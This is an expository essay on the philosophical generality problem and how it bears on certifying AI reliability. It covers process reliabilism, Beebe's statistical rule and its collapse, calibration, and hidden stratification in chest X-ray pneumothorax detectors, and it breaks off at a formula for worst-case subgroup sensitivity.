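# How to divide an AI system when assessing its reliability

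## Why one AI system has many reliability figures

The reliability of an AI system is the share of its outputs that are correct over a stated set of cases. Developers usually test the system on a fixed set of questions or images and report the share it gets right as an accuracy score. Buyers and regulators use this score to decide whether people may depend on the system. A system can answer nearly every question of one kind correctly and fail at most questions of another, so its reliability depends on which cases an assessor groups together. There is usually more than one defensible way to group them.

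Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, call this difficulty the generality problem and have written about it since the 1970s.

### Reliable processes, tokens and types

The generality problem arose in process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable type of process produced it. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) wanted to explain what makes a belief justified without using "justified", "reasonable" or any related term. He thought earlier proposals failed because they ignored how a person comes to hold the belief. For example, someone can believe a complicated theorem because of muddled reasoning, and that belief is unjustified even though the theorem could not be false.

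So Goldman looked at what causes beliefs. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation lead to many false beliefs, and people regard those beliefs as unjustified. Perception, memory and good reasoning lead mostly to true ones. Degrees of justification follow the same pattern. A person who believes they have just seen a mountain goat is better justified after a good look from 30 yards than after a distant glimpse, and distant glimpses mislead people more often. Goldman did not require perfect reliability, and left the threshold vague because the everyday concept of justification is vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) places it above one half, presumably well above.

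The theory depends on a distinction between tokens and types. A process token is one dated occurrence of a process, such as a model producing one answer to one question. A process type is a kind of process that many tokens belong to. A token happens once, and its output is right or wrong. As Goldman pointed out, only a type can have a statistical property such as yielding truths 80% of the time, so only types have a reliability.

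A programmer pastes a crashing function into a chatbot, which replies that the loop runs one step too far. That reply is an instance of language-model output, of this model's output on code, and of this model's output on off-by-one errors, as programmers call this kind of bug. Suppose thorough testing gave reliability figures of 75% for language models in general, 88% for this model on code, and 97% for this model on off-by-one errors. All three figures would be correct, but the programmer would still need a reason to use one rather than another when deciding how far to trust the reply.

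### The generality problem

The generality problem is how to determine which of a token's many types is the one whose reliability counts. Conee and Feldman (1998) illustrate it with an example in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*. Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple close by and believes that there is a maple near the house. The process that produced his belief is a visual process, a process of judging a tree's species by its leaf shape and, because of the window pane, a process of classifying a tree behind a solid obstruction. People who try to classify trees behind solid obstructions are generally wrong, although Smith can see through the pane. Every property of the token yields another type, so the list of types is endless, and their reliability varies widely.

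Richard Feldman's *Reliability and Justification* (1985) had already described the problems with choosing a type that is too narrow or too broad. An assessor can define a type so narrowly that it has only one member. Goldman had recognized that if reliability means actual frequency, such a type is either completely reliable or completely unreliable. For example, "this model's reply to this exact message, at 2:07 this afternoon" has a reliability of 100% if the reply is right and 0% if it is wrong. That figure is no use to anyone who does not already know whether the reply is right.

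Types with many members can also be too narrow. Conee and Feldman imagine that Smith knows what elm leaves look like. Jones instead counts the notches on a leaf, divides by a "tree number" of six, gets nine, and concludes that the tree is an elm because nine is the magic number for elms. If the type covers only processes that begin with exactly that leaf pattern and end in the belief "elm", then Smith and Jones both use a perfectly reliable process, because only elms have that pattern. Jones's numerology doesn't affect the figure, though a theory about processes should account for it.

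A type can also be so broad that it mixes good beliefs with bad. In Feldman's example, a person looks at a distant hill and believes both that an animal is standing there and that it is a mountain goat. "Vision at a distance" gives the two beliefs the same reliability, although the more cautious one may well be better justified. "This model on code" similarly groups a missing bracket with a fault that appears only when two programs write to one file at the same instant. A user who applies 88% to both will probably trust the model too little on the bracket and too much on the file-writing fault.

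Conee and Feldman set three requirements for any solution. First, it must be principled, so a theorist can't pick types case by case to fit a verdict already reached. They compare a theorist who says only that "the relevant type" must be reliable to a racing tipster who says that the suitable type of horse wins. Neither claim has content until someone explains in general terms what makes a type relevant or suitable. Second, the solution must give sensible verdicts, so that the reliability of the chosen types rises and falls with the justification of the beliefs. Third, it must stay true to reliabilism. A theorist could get plausible results by sorting all processes into "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence", but then evidence, rather than reliability, would explain why beliefs are justified. A software vendor does much the same thing by quoting accuracy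 "when the system is working properly".

Conee and Feldman tried types from common sense, from psychology and from the context of conversation. They judged the prospects of solving the generality problem "worse than bleak" and took this as a reason to give up process reliabilism. Juan Comesaña argued in 2006 that any theory that requires a justified belief to be properly based on its evidence, as most theories do, must also deal with the problem.

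Bishop (2009), in *Why the generality problem is everybody’s problem*, reaches a similar conclusion through a case that resembles using AI. Sandra, a doctor, has to judge whether a heart-attack patient is at high risk of dying within 30 days. She knows of a simple decision tree that is more accurate than doctors at this. It checks whether the patient's lowest systolic blood pressure in the first 24 hours was above 91, then whether the patient is older than 62.5, then whether the heart is beating abnormally fast. Sandra follows the tree and concludes that the patient is at low risk. Any plausible theory should count her belief as justified, and the obvious explanation is that she knows the method is reliable. But her reasoning on this occasion is also a token of countless other types, some of them unreliable, so we still need to explain why the record of this type counts.

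Choosing a method deliberately, as Sandra chose the decision tree, does not make it the relevant type. Bishop illustrates this with a character called Paula, who does several thousand simple sums between noon and 4:55 and spends the next five minutes forming absurdly hopeful beliefs about her future. She defends those beliefs by citing the excellent record of the type "beliefs I formed between noon and five", which she chose as deliberately as Sandra chose hers. Some epistemologists deny that theories built on evidence face a parallel problem, but that dispute matters less for assessing AI than the two cases do. Anyone who relies on a system because of its test record is in Sandra's position, and a test made up mostly of easy questions can, without anyone intending it, make the system's answers to hard questions look reliable in the same way that Paula's sums make her hopeful beliefs look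 reliable.

Probability theory has a closely related problem, called the reference class problem. An event belongs to many classes with different frequencies, so the probability someone assigns to it depends on the class they use. The philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that the problem arises on every leading interpretation of probability, including those that do not define it by frequency. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, gives the example of Angelina Jolie, whose doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. The number presumably came from data on women with a particular genetic mutation, and other doctors might have used other categories. Höltgen concludes that every probability depends on a chosen abstraction, a decision about which facts of the situation to use. If that is right, the chatbot's reply about the loop has no single true reliability,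 but an assessor can still ask which abstraction leads to good decisions.

### What a test score estimates

A test score has an exact statistical meaning if the test cases are drawn at random from a single probability distribution. Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain this in *Reliability in Machine Learning*. Let P be a probability distribution over pairs (X, Y), where X is an input, such as an email, and Y is its correct label, such as "spam". A model is a function f from inputs to labels. Its accuracy is the probability that f(X) = Y for a pair drawn at random from P. If a tester samples N pairs from P, the model's success rate on them is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy, which means that over many repetitions of the test, the estimates would average out at the true value. When N is large, the estimate is unlikely to be far from the true value.

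The guarantee fails if developers have used the test cases to pick the model, because the estimate will then tend to overstate the model's reliability. Grote and colleagues take the strict view that a test set can be used only once. The guarantee also doesn't cover cases from a different distribution, which often arise in deployment. For instance, as the virus behind COVID-19 mutated, many of the early symptoms no longer helped predict the disease.

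Whoever draws up a test chooses P, and P fixes both which kinds of case count and how often each kind turns up. The effect of that choice is easy to calculate. Divide the cases into a partition, that is, into parts that do not overlap and together cover everything, and call each part a cell. Let w_k be the share of cases that fall in cell k and r_k the system's accuracy in that cell. The aggregate score A, the single accuracy figure for the whole test, is then a weighted average:

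A = Σ w_k r_k

Suppose a test has 900 routine questions, of which a model gets 98% right, and 100 hard ones, of which it gets 40% right. That makes 882 + 40 = 922 correct answers, an aggregate score of 92.2%. If half the questions people ask in practice are hard, the model's accuracy in use is 0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 40% = 69%, even though it does as well on each kind of question as it did on the test. The mix of questions can also change which of two models is more accurate. A rival that gets 90% of both kinds right scores lower on the test, 90% to 92.2%, but is more accurate wherever hard questions make up more than about 14% of the total.

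One score is enough when accuracy is the same in every cell, since the weights then make no difference. It is also enough to forecast the number of errors when accuracy varies but the mix of cases in use matches the mix in the test. It may not be enough to forecast the total cost when some errors cost more than others. Höltgen calls a set of predictions calibrated when their sum equals the number of predicted events that occur, and proves that such predictions give the right total of gains and losses if they are calibrated within each group of equally important outcomes. Calibration over the whole set is not enough for that. Suppose a wrong answer costs $1 on a routine question and $10 on a hard one. The model above makes 18 routine errors and 60 hard ones, which cost $618 in total. Someone who knew only the aggregate score, and so expected a 7.8% error rate on both kinds of question, would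 predict the right number of errors but budget only about $148.

Reweighting corrects only for a new mix of the same cells. If the hard questions in use are harder than the hard questions in the test, the reliability within that cell, r_k, has changed, and the formula cannot recover the new value.

### Four ways to divide, and a separate choice

An assessor who wants more than an aggregate score needs a way to divide the cases into cells. One way is to group them by measured reliability, so that the system is equally accurate on all the cases in a cell. The assessor starts from test results and looks for features, such as the length of a program, that separate cases with high accuracy from cases with low accuracy. Repeating this until no admissible factor divides a cell into parts with different reliabilities produces homogeneous classes.

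Dividing a system by task means grouping its work by the kind of problem it has to solve, such as finding a bug or translating a letter. People can list the tasks before any testing, and users will recognise them. But accuracy can vary within a task, as the missing bracket and the clashing programs show.

A system's function is what people use its output for. One programmer treats a chatbot's reply as a hint to check, while a company lets the same model change its payment software without supervision. The task is the same, but the functions require different levels of accuracy. Regulators use the related concept of intended use, which means the purpose, users and population for which a maker or regulator says a system is meant.

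An AI system can be divided by architecture, that is, by what produces the output. Within a model, the unit is the mechanism, the internal steps that lead from an input to an output, and two mechanisms in one model may differ in accuracy. A larger unit is the arrangement, which is the model together with the records, tools, checkers and reviewers that act on its output for a given task. Some philosophers assess the whole practice around a system, including its people and rules. Goldman faced the same question about where a process stops and, with some hesitation, counted only events inside the believer's nervous system. Goldman also introduced conditional reliability, the share of true outputs among cases where the inputs are true, because sound reasoning cannot be expected to turn false premises into true conclusions. That idea is useful for assessing arrangements, since when a chatbot reasons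 correctly from an out-of-date document and gives a wrong answer, the fault lies in the records.

After choosing a type in any of these ways, the assessor still has to choose a range of evaluation to get a reliability figure. This range is the set of cases within the type over which to compute reliability. Conee and Feldman treat this choice as a second task for reliabilists, separate from the generality problem. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, likewise asks which "domain of situations" matters once the process is given, and mentions situations close to the believer's own and situations normal for the process.

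Frise (2017), in *The reliability problem for reliabilism*, shows that choosing a type of process and choosing the period over which to assess it are separate choices. Forecasting storms from observations is one type of process. Better instruments have made it more accurate than it used to be, and a more erratic climate could make it less accurate again. Someone who has chosen that type must still decide whether to count last century's forecasts or next century's. Frise admits that someone could include the dates in the type, but this would produce types such as "visual experience between the years 2000 and 2034", which nobody would otherwise think of using.

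For the chatbot, an assessor who moves from "this model on code" to "this model on off-by-one errors" chooses a narrower type. One who keeps "this model on code" but counts only the questions that one company's staff have asked in the past six months restricts the range. Counting only cases similar to the one in hand also restricts the range, as does a permit that confines a driverless car to certain roads and weather. The permit leaves the type, driving by that software, unchanged. If the type is too broad, the assessor has to split it and report more than one figure. If the range is wrong, one figure may be enough, provided the assessor recomputes it over cases like those the system will handle.

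### What certification needs

Certifying a system means deciding that people may rely on it for some purpose. Process reliabilism does not have to support such a decision. It assigns a status to beliefs that people already hold, and it can appeal to facts that nobody knows. Goldman allows that a person may have a justified belief without being able to tell that it is justified. He also leaves open whether reliability means the frequency of truth in actual cases over the long run, or in merely possible cases as well. A certifier must decide before the system goes into use, based on a limited number of test results, and must set a number for the reliability threshold that Goldman left vague.

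Conee and Feldman require a rule that identifies the relevant type for every belief with a definite status. A certifier's job is easier in this respect, because a certifier can publish several figures for one system, or approve it for some cells and refuse it for others, without identifying the relevant type for every answer. Conee and Feldman's verdict on reliabilism therefore does not show that certification is impossible.

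The choice of cells still needs a principled basis, and this matters more where money is at stake, because a vendor who is allowed to choose the cells after seeing the results can nearly always find a set that makes the system look good. Grote and colleagues warn about picking a model on the test data, and the same warning applies to picking cells. If someone chose a cell by looking at certain cases, its accuracy needs to be measured on new ones. Users must also be able to tell which cell a case belongs to before they know whether the output is correct, so no one can use a cell such as "questions this model gets right", even though its accuracy is perfect.

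The amount of data also limits how finely the questions can be divided. In the example above, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 2 percentage points for the aggregate score on 1,000 questions, and about 10 points for the 100 hard ones. Sorting the questions by ten yes-or-no features would create 1,024 possible cells, more than there are questions. If a cell has ten questions and the system answers them all correctly, its error rate there could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that the error rate in a cell is below 1%, a certifier needs about 300 questions from that cell, all answered correctly.

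## Beebe's proposal: divide a process until its parts are equally reliable

In 2004 the philosopher James Beebe proposed a statistical rule for finding the relevant type of a belief-forming process. An assessor starts with a broad type and keeps dividing it until the parts are equally reliable. The relevant type for a particular belief is the final part that contains that belief. Goldman later listed this among four proposals that deserved special attention. Such a rule would also be useful for AI systems, because it would settle how finely to divide a system's cases without letting the vendor choose.

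### The tri-level condition

Beebe first narrows the field of types, using an idea from the neuroscientist David Marr. Marr held that a full account of an information-processing system needs three levels: the problem the system solves, the algorithm by which it solves the problem, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. Under Beebe's tri-level condition, a type can determine whether a belief is justified only if all its tokens

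- solve the same type of information-processing problem,
- use the same procedure or algorithm to solve it, and
- share the same cognitive architecture, meaning the complete set of a system's fundamental cognitive capacities.

The tokens need not share the same physical parts, since two physically different systems can run the same process.

Most of the types Conee and Feldman listed for Smith's belief about the maple do not meet this condition. "Vision" covers many different problems. "Relying on leaf shape to classify a tree" comes closer because it at least suggests a pattern-recognition problem, but people could solve it by many procedures, including Jones's numerology.

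The condition still leaves too many types. If the tokens of a type share a problem, an algorithm and an architecture, so do the tokens of any narrower type within it. Both "identifying trees by this procedure" and "identifying trees by this procedure, in middle-aged men, on Wednesdays" meet the condition. Beebe therefore needs a second step to remove the irrelevant detail.

Dutant and Olsson (2013) point out in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* that one token can also solve several problems at once. For example, a single token lets Smith identify the species of a tree he can see, identify the species of that particular tree, and find out whether there are maples nearby. In the same way, the chatbot's reply about the loop solves the problems of finding an off-by-one error, finding a bug and answering a programmer's question. Anyone who picks one of these descriptions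 has already made part of the choice that the rule was supposed to make.

### The broadest homogeneous class

The second step depends on statistical relevance. Let T be a type of process and F a feature that some of its tokens have, such as happening in bright light. F is statistically relevant to T if

P(true | T and F) ≠ P(true | T)

A feature is statistically relevant to a type T if tokens of T with that feature yield true beliefs more or less often than tokens of T in general. A type is homogeneous if no feature is statistically relevant to it. The relevant type for a token is the broadest homogeneous type that contains the token and satisfies the tri-level condition.

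Dutant and Olsson explain the rule with light and distance. To put invented numbers on their example, suppose that Smith looks at trees equally often in four conditions and identifies them correctly at these rates:

| | Bright light | Dim light |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the tree | 96% | 80% |
| Far from the tree | 74% | 30% |

Smith is right 70% of the time overall. Up close he is right 88% of the time, so distance is relevant and the whole type is not homogeneous. Among the close cases, he is right 96% of the time in bright light, so light is relevant too. He saw the maple up close on a sunny afternoon, so the assessor moves to the close cases in bright light. If Smith does equally well there on every day of the week, the day is irrelevant and the assessor stops dividing. The type restricted to Wednesdays is also homogeneous, but the rule excludes it because it is not the broadest such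 type. The assessor therefore assigns Smith's belief a reliability of 96%.

Beebe's proposal divides a system by task when it requires a common problem, by what produces the output when it requires a common algorithm and architecture, and by reliability when it applies the statistical rule. It does not take into account what people use the output for. Beebe treats homogeneity as objective, so a process is homogeneous only if no relevant feature exists, even one that nobody knows of or could use in practice.

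In theory, the rule avoids both faults Feldman described. Requiring homogeneity keeps types from being too broad, and Beebe hoped that preferring the broadest homogeneous type would avoid types with a single member.

### Why reliability collapses into truth

Beebe did not prove that his rule always selects a type, and Goldman wondered whether a suitable partition always exists. Dutant and Olsson proved that when one does exist, a belief's reliability depends only on whether the belief is true.

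If a type T yields some true beliefs and some false ones, P(true | T) lies between 0 and 1. Let T+ be the part of T that contains every token with a true output, and T− the part that contains every token with a false one. Then P(true | T+) = 1 and P(true | T−) = 0. Both differ from P(true | T), so T is not homogeneous. The tri-level condition does not exclude T+ or T−, because any part of a type that satisfies the condition satisfies it too. A homogeneous type must therefore have a reliability of exactly 1 or exactly 0, so any type the rule selects is perfectly reliable if the belief is true and perfectly unreliable if it is false.

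Suppose an image classifier labels 100 pictures of trees and gets 80 right, an aggregate score of 80%. The feature "correct" divides these outputs into 80 with a reliability of 100% and 20 with a reliability of 0%. No feature divides either group into parts with different reliabilities, so the division ends there.

The result is just as bad for reliabilism. Suppose someone believes out of wishful thinking that they have won a prize, and happens to be right. If the rule selects a type for this belief, the type is perfectly reliable, so reliabilism counts the belief as justified. If it selects no type, it has not solved the generality problem.

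### Attempts to stop the collapse

Dutant and Olsson tried several repairs on Beebe's behalf. One is to count a feature as relevant only if it moves the process's reliability across r, the threshold for justification, in either direction. If r is 90%, the classifier as a whole falls below the threshold and T+ lies above it, so the 80 correct labels still split off. If r is 75%, the whole lies above the threshold and T− falls below it, so the 20 wrong labels split off. Wherever the threshold is, correct outputs end up in a type that counts as reliable and wrong outputs in a type that does not.

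Another repair is to count a feature as relevant only if it changes reliability by more than some amount k. For the classifier, a k of 20 percentage points excludes T+, which differs from the whole by 20 points, but not T−, which differs by 80. In any type that mixes true and false outputs, T+ differs from the whole by at least 50 points if the type's reliability is 50% or lower, and T− does if it is higher. So any k below 50 points counts at least one of the two as relevant. With a k of 50 points, an assessor would have to treat a feature that lowers reliability from 95% to 50% as irrelevant.

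The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon had already dealt with divisions like T+ and T− in 1971, in work on the reference class problem. Salmon took the probability of a single event from the broadest homogeneous class that contains it. Beebe adapted this idea but left out Salmon's restriction on which features may divide a class. Suppose someone draws red, white and blue balls from an urn, and we want to find the probability of red. Under Salmon's restriction, we may single out every third draw, every draw that follows a red one, or every draw made while the sky is cloudy. We may not single out the draws of a red ball, or of a ball whose colour is at the opposite end of the spectrum from violet, because no one can tell which draws these are without knowing the colour drawn.

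Restoring Salmon's restriction removes T+ and T− and so blocks the proof, but Dutant and Olsson found another counterexample. Suppose Smith calls any tree with biggish leaves a maple. This is a poor method, and his belief that the tree outside his window is a maple is unjustified even though it is true. Suppose also that his method is right about 20% of the big-leaved trees in his region, but 90% of those in streets where maples grow. The condition "in a street where maples grow" doesn't obviously refer to whether Smith is right, so Salmon's restriction seems to allow dividing the cases that way. If Smith lives in one of those streets, the rule may count his belief as reliably formed.

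Beebe cannot exclude the feature merely because it raises Smith's chance of being right, since good light does that too. Even if he found a reason to exclude it, other features would take its place, such as "where there were maples a few seconds ago" or "near DNA of a kind found only in maples". Dutant and Olsson attribute the problem to the purpose of Salmon's rule, which is to find the probability of one event given everything relevant about its circumstances. Favourable circumstances can make a belief very likely to be true without making the method behind it any better.

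The last repair they consider restricts features to natural kinds, the categories that appear in laws of nature. "Yields a true belief" is probably not a natural kind, and "near maple trees" may not be one either. But psychologists, neurologists and chemists classify the same process differently, and it is unclear why one science should take priority. If an assessor combines their categories, the resulting classes may not appear in any law. Using only physics would give a single scheme, but a purely physical description of a process seems to have little bearing on whether processes of that type lead to the truth.

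Even without the collapse, the rule can select more than one type. In Dutant and Olsson's example, a process has two features, B and C, and four outputs, one for each combination of their presence or absence. The output is wrong only when both features are absent, so overall reliability is 3/4. An assessor who divides by B first stops at the outputs with B, and one who divides by C first stops at the outputs with C, because all the outputs in each group are correct. An output with both features therefore belongs to two equally eligible types, neither of which contains the other.

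This refutes Beebe's assumption that repeated division leads to a single type, but it affects the reliability figures less. When two homogeneous types overlap, the overlap is part of each. As long as membership in either type is an admissible feature, the overlap must have the same reliability as each type, so the two types are equally reliable.

### Kampa's repair and Tolly's reply

Kampa's *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem* (2018) accepts the collapse proof but tries to save the statistical approach. He allows an assessor to move from a type to one of its parts only if the part involves a narrower problem, method or kind of system. Suppose a type has five tokens, three with true outputs and two with false ones, and all five solve the same problem by the same method on the same kind of system. The three successes then cannot form a type of their own, and all five beliefs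 get a reliability of 60%. The classifier's 100 labels likewise keep their reliability of 80%, and an assessor cannot divide them by date or day of the week.

Beebe's proposal also seems to leave out light and weather, although they clearly affect how reliable vision is. Kampa replies that an information-processing problem is a mapping from inputs to outputs, so a smaller set of inputs makes a narrower problem. In his example, two people correctly conclude that there is a duck in the pond, but one sees it in good conditions and the other in bad conditions, perhaps in fog. Their visual inputs differ, so their beliefs can belong to different types, and the belief formed in good conditions can be better justified.

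Kampa also considers a critic who defines the problem, method and system so exactly that only one token process fits. He answers that another person could in principle solve the very same problem in the same way. This is easy to imagine for software, since any number of copies of a model can process the same input.

Tolly (2019) argues in *Rejecting the New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem* that Kampa's proposal faces a dilemma. On one interpretation, its types are far too narrow. On the other, it does not make clear which beliefs are justified according to reliabilism.

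If every smaller set of inputs makes a narrower problem, then labelling the 80 pictures that the image classifier gets right is a narrower problem than labelling all 100, so the assessor may treat those 80 pictures as a type with a reliability of 100%, and the collapse returns. If only some smaller sets count, Kampa has to specify which. He compares narrower inputs to narrower concepts, as mauve is narrower than purple. This comparison suggests that sunny pictures count and an arbitrary list of 80 pictures does not, but it does not settle whether "pictures taken near maple trees" counts.

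### A right answer from a bad method

Lyons's *Algorithm and Parameters* gives a simpler example of what is wrong with picking out a system's successes. Someone who has to multiply two numbers adds them instead. Asked for 2 × 2, they correctly answer 4. But adding gives the right product for only two of the 100 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 9, (0, 0) and (2, 2), so the method is 2% reliable across the 100 pairs. Whether both numbers are 2 is a feature of the question that anyone can check without knowing the answer, so Salmon's restriction permits dividing the questions by it. When both numbers are 2, the method is 100% reliable. Lyons concludes that this person's belief that 2 × 2 is 4 is as unjustified as everything else they come to believe by adding.

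An assessor of an AI system has a practical reason to reject such a cell. If the assessor picked 2 × 2 because the system got it right, that success is no evidence about any other question. An assessor who certified the system for small even numbers on that basis would find that it gives 6 for 2 × 4. Certifying it for 2 × 2 alone would avoid the mistake but cover only a question whose answer the assessor already knew.

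Lyons, whose own theory divides processes by algorithm and by general conditions that affect processing, draws a further conclusion that certifiers should not adopt. A person might use one algorithm to identify all birds and, without knowing it, do much better with some species than with others. Lyons holds that, if nothing else about the processing differs, her beliefs about all the species are equally justified. If the algorithm is good overall, this includes her beliefs about a species she always gets wrong. Beebe's rule would give the species different reliability figures, and Lyons reports that Bishop and another philosopher, Klemens Kappel, also think the beliefs differ in justification.

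Whatever the right view of justification is, ornithologists who count birds with an app need to know which species it misidentifies, even if the same algorithm handles them all. The multiplication example is a reason not to choose a cell because of its successes, but it doesn't count against assessing each species separately once tests on new pictures have confirmed that accuracy differs between them.

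### Which results carry over to certification

A certifier cannot use T+ and T−, because users have to recognise which cell a case belongs to before anyone has judged the output. This requirement excludes much the same divisions as Salmon's restriction, but it is easier to apply. The certifier asks what information the user will have and when, without having to decide whether the definition of a feature refers to the outcome.

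Certifiers also have less reason than epistemologists to object to "near maple trees". Smith's surroundings do not make his method good, but a certifier wants to know how often a system's outputs will be correct where people use it. Suppose a classifier labels every big-leaved tree a maple, and a parks department uses it only on maple-lined streets, which the department can find on a map. For that department, the right accuracy figure is 90%. The certificate has to state the restriction, because the classifier's accuracy across the whole region is 20%.

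But observability alone does not prevent the collapse. The pictures are observable, so an assessor could list the file names of the 80 that the classifier got right and call that list a cell. The list picks out the same outputs as T+ without mentioning correctness.

Calibration researchers face a similar problem. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduces a standard called multicalibration, which requires a model's predicted probabilities to be approximately calibrated within every group in a chosen family. The family cannot include every possible group, because the predictions would then have to be essentially perfect, and a small sample does not contain enough information for that. It therefore includes only sufficiently large groups that a limited computation can identify from a case's own data, such as by checking a combination of four attributes. A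 certifier could put the same two limits on cells. A cell defined by a list of 80 file names would fail the second limit if the permitted attributes were things like light and distance.

With such limits, a certifier can't claim objective homogeneity, only that no factor on a stated list divides a cell into parts that differ in reliability. Other factors may still do so, because groups chosen in advance can leave out groups that matter. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) makes this criticism of multicalibration and proposes looking for additional groups in what the model has learned.

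An assessor who tests the listed factors one at a time can also miss a difference in reliability that depends on a combination of them. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of pictures taken by camera A during the day or camera B at night, but on 65% of those taken by A at night or B during the day. If the four groups are the same size, the classifier scores 80% on each camera's pictures and 80% on both day and night pictures. Neither factor looks relevant on its own, but dividing the pictures by both shows a 30-point difference in accuracy.

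Two of the repairs that failed for Beebe become useful once correctness and lists of successes are set aside. A regulator who requires 90% accuracy can leave day and dusk in one cell if the system scores 96% by day and 92% at dusk, but must separate them if it scores 85% at dusk. A certifier can also ignore differences smaller than some k, chosen according to how much harm errors cause. This addresses Kampa's objection that there seems to be no principled way to tell significant differences in reliability from insignificant ones.

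If the assessor tolerates small differences, two overlapping cells no longer need to have the same reliability. Each may differ from the overlap by up to k, so they may differ from each other by up to 2k. With a k of 5 percentage points, the same case could fall in a cell that is 85% reliable or one that is 95% reliable, depending on which factor the assessor used first. A certifier therefore needs to fix both the factors and the order of division before seeing the results.

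Even a well-chosen cell gives the reliability of a class of outputs, but a user usually wants to know about a single output. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) makes a similar point about people, which is that we can measure average outcomes in sufficiently large classes but not an individual's probability. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) argues that anyone who reads a calibrated risk score as an individual's own probability presumes a solution to the reference class problem. Anyone with such a solution could work out the individual's probability directly and would not need the assurance of calibration. Likewise, a certificate that gives 96% for close pictures in bright light applies to pictures of that kind, so a user who notices a smudge on the lens has good reason to trust the label less.

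## Chest X-ray models: searching the test data for groups where accuracy falls

A certifier can list factors such as light and distance in advance, but nobody may have recorded the factor that matters. Researchers found this problem in models that read medical images. A label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour, and a model can do badly on one kind while its score for the whole label stays high. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) called this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*.

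### Collapsed lungs with and without a chest drain

Their most striking example concerns pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and the lung collapses. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. The team examined an existing neural network trained on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. The labels cover 14 conditions, including pneumothorax, but do not record chest drains.

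A radiologist looked through the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the collapsed lungs in the test set as drained or undrained, so that the team could evaluate the network on each group separately. They used the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random X-ray with the condition than to a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

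About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall figure mostly measured performance on patients whose doctors had already found and treated the problem. A hospital would want a detector mainly for collapses that nobody has noticed yet, because a collapse can kill if untreated but is usually harmless once treated. The network was much worse at finding these unnoticed collapses.

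A doctor using the network does not yet know whether the lung has collapsed, so the doctor can use the cell "X-rays without a drain" but not "collapsed lungs without a drain". When the network reported a collapse, it was right 90% of the time on X-rays with a drain and 60% of the time on those without one.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried listing the groups in advance. A radiologist sorted hip fractures by location and appearance, and the team tested a fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994 on each group. The detector's sensitivity, the share of real cases it finds, was 98.1% overall but 90.0% for subtle fractures and 91.1% for a less common type. This approach finds only the groups that a specialist thinks of. Looking through the detector's errors can reveal groups that no specialist listed, but the auditor has to spot the pattern, which is difficult if the group is rare.

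The third approach used an algorithm to group the X-rays by how the network represented them internally. Among X-rays of collapsed lungs, 84% of a low-error group showed chest drains, compared with 17% of a high-error group. On a collection of bone and joint X-rays, the algorithm barely separated the groups the radiologist had identified.

### What later studies find

The drain problem persists in newer models. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models trained on X-rays paired with text. Five detected collapsed lungs better when there was a drain. The sixth was no better than chance at detecting collapsed lungs on another dataset, so the absence of a drain could hardly lower its accuracy.

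In *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) trained only a simple final layer on top of each of eight large image models, then tested them on the smallest quarter of lung collapses in their data. When the X-ray showed a chest tube, the best model found 96.7% of these small collapses. When it didn't, all eight did no better than guessing. Retraining the whole network raised the best model's sensitivity without a tube to 72.0%. In these data, 77% of patients with a small collapse had a tube, compared with 11% of patients without a collapse, so a model could score well by detecting tubes.

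Not every detector has this weakness. Seah and colleagues (2021, *BMJ Open*) explain that drains and collapsed lungs are closely linked in public datasets, which lack labels that would separate the two. They tested a detector with more comprehensive training and treated an AUC difference of more than 0.05 as clinically significant. By that standard, they found it no worse in any subgroup than in the whole test set, where its AUC for simple collapses was 0.981.

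*Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (Nakamura, Wada and colleagues, 2026) reports a different factor, the size of the lung collapse, for a commercial product tested on emergency and intensive-care patients lying on their backs. The product found 61.0% of collapses overall, 97.4% of those more than 35 mm deep and 44.9% of smaller ones. Chest tubes made no detectable difference, as they were present in 45% of the collapses it found and 42% of those it missed.

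Doctors can often manage the smaller collapses without a drain, so this product performs best where a miss would do the most harm. But the team measured size on CT scans, and a doctor who has only the X-ray cannot tell which size group a patient belongs to. The doctor can still use the two figures to interpret a negative result, which makes a large collapse unlikely but is only weak evidence against a small one.

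A certifier therefore cannot assume that the drain division from one detector is right for another, and the available records may not suggest a better one. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to recognise enlarged hearts and used an algorithm to sort the X-rays into 15 groups. Accuracy was around 90% in most groups but below 60% in some. Dividing the same X-rays by recorded attributes, such as age, sex and other illnesses, produced no group with accuracy that low. The low-accuracy groups did not correspond to any of those attributes, so they were hard to describe to a doctor.

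Published evidence on commercial products rarely allows even the simpler comparisons. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, reviewed 545 validation studies of radiology products. Only 77 gave both the accuracy and the number of patients for groups defined by age, sex or ethnicity. When a study reports only an overall figure, a reader can still work out how bad a group's result might be. If the overall sensitivity is S and the group contains a share x of the patients with the disease, the lowest possible sensitivity in the group is

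S_min = 1 − (1 − S)/x

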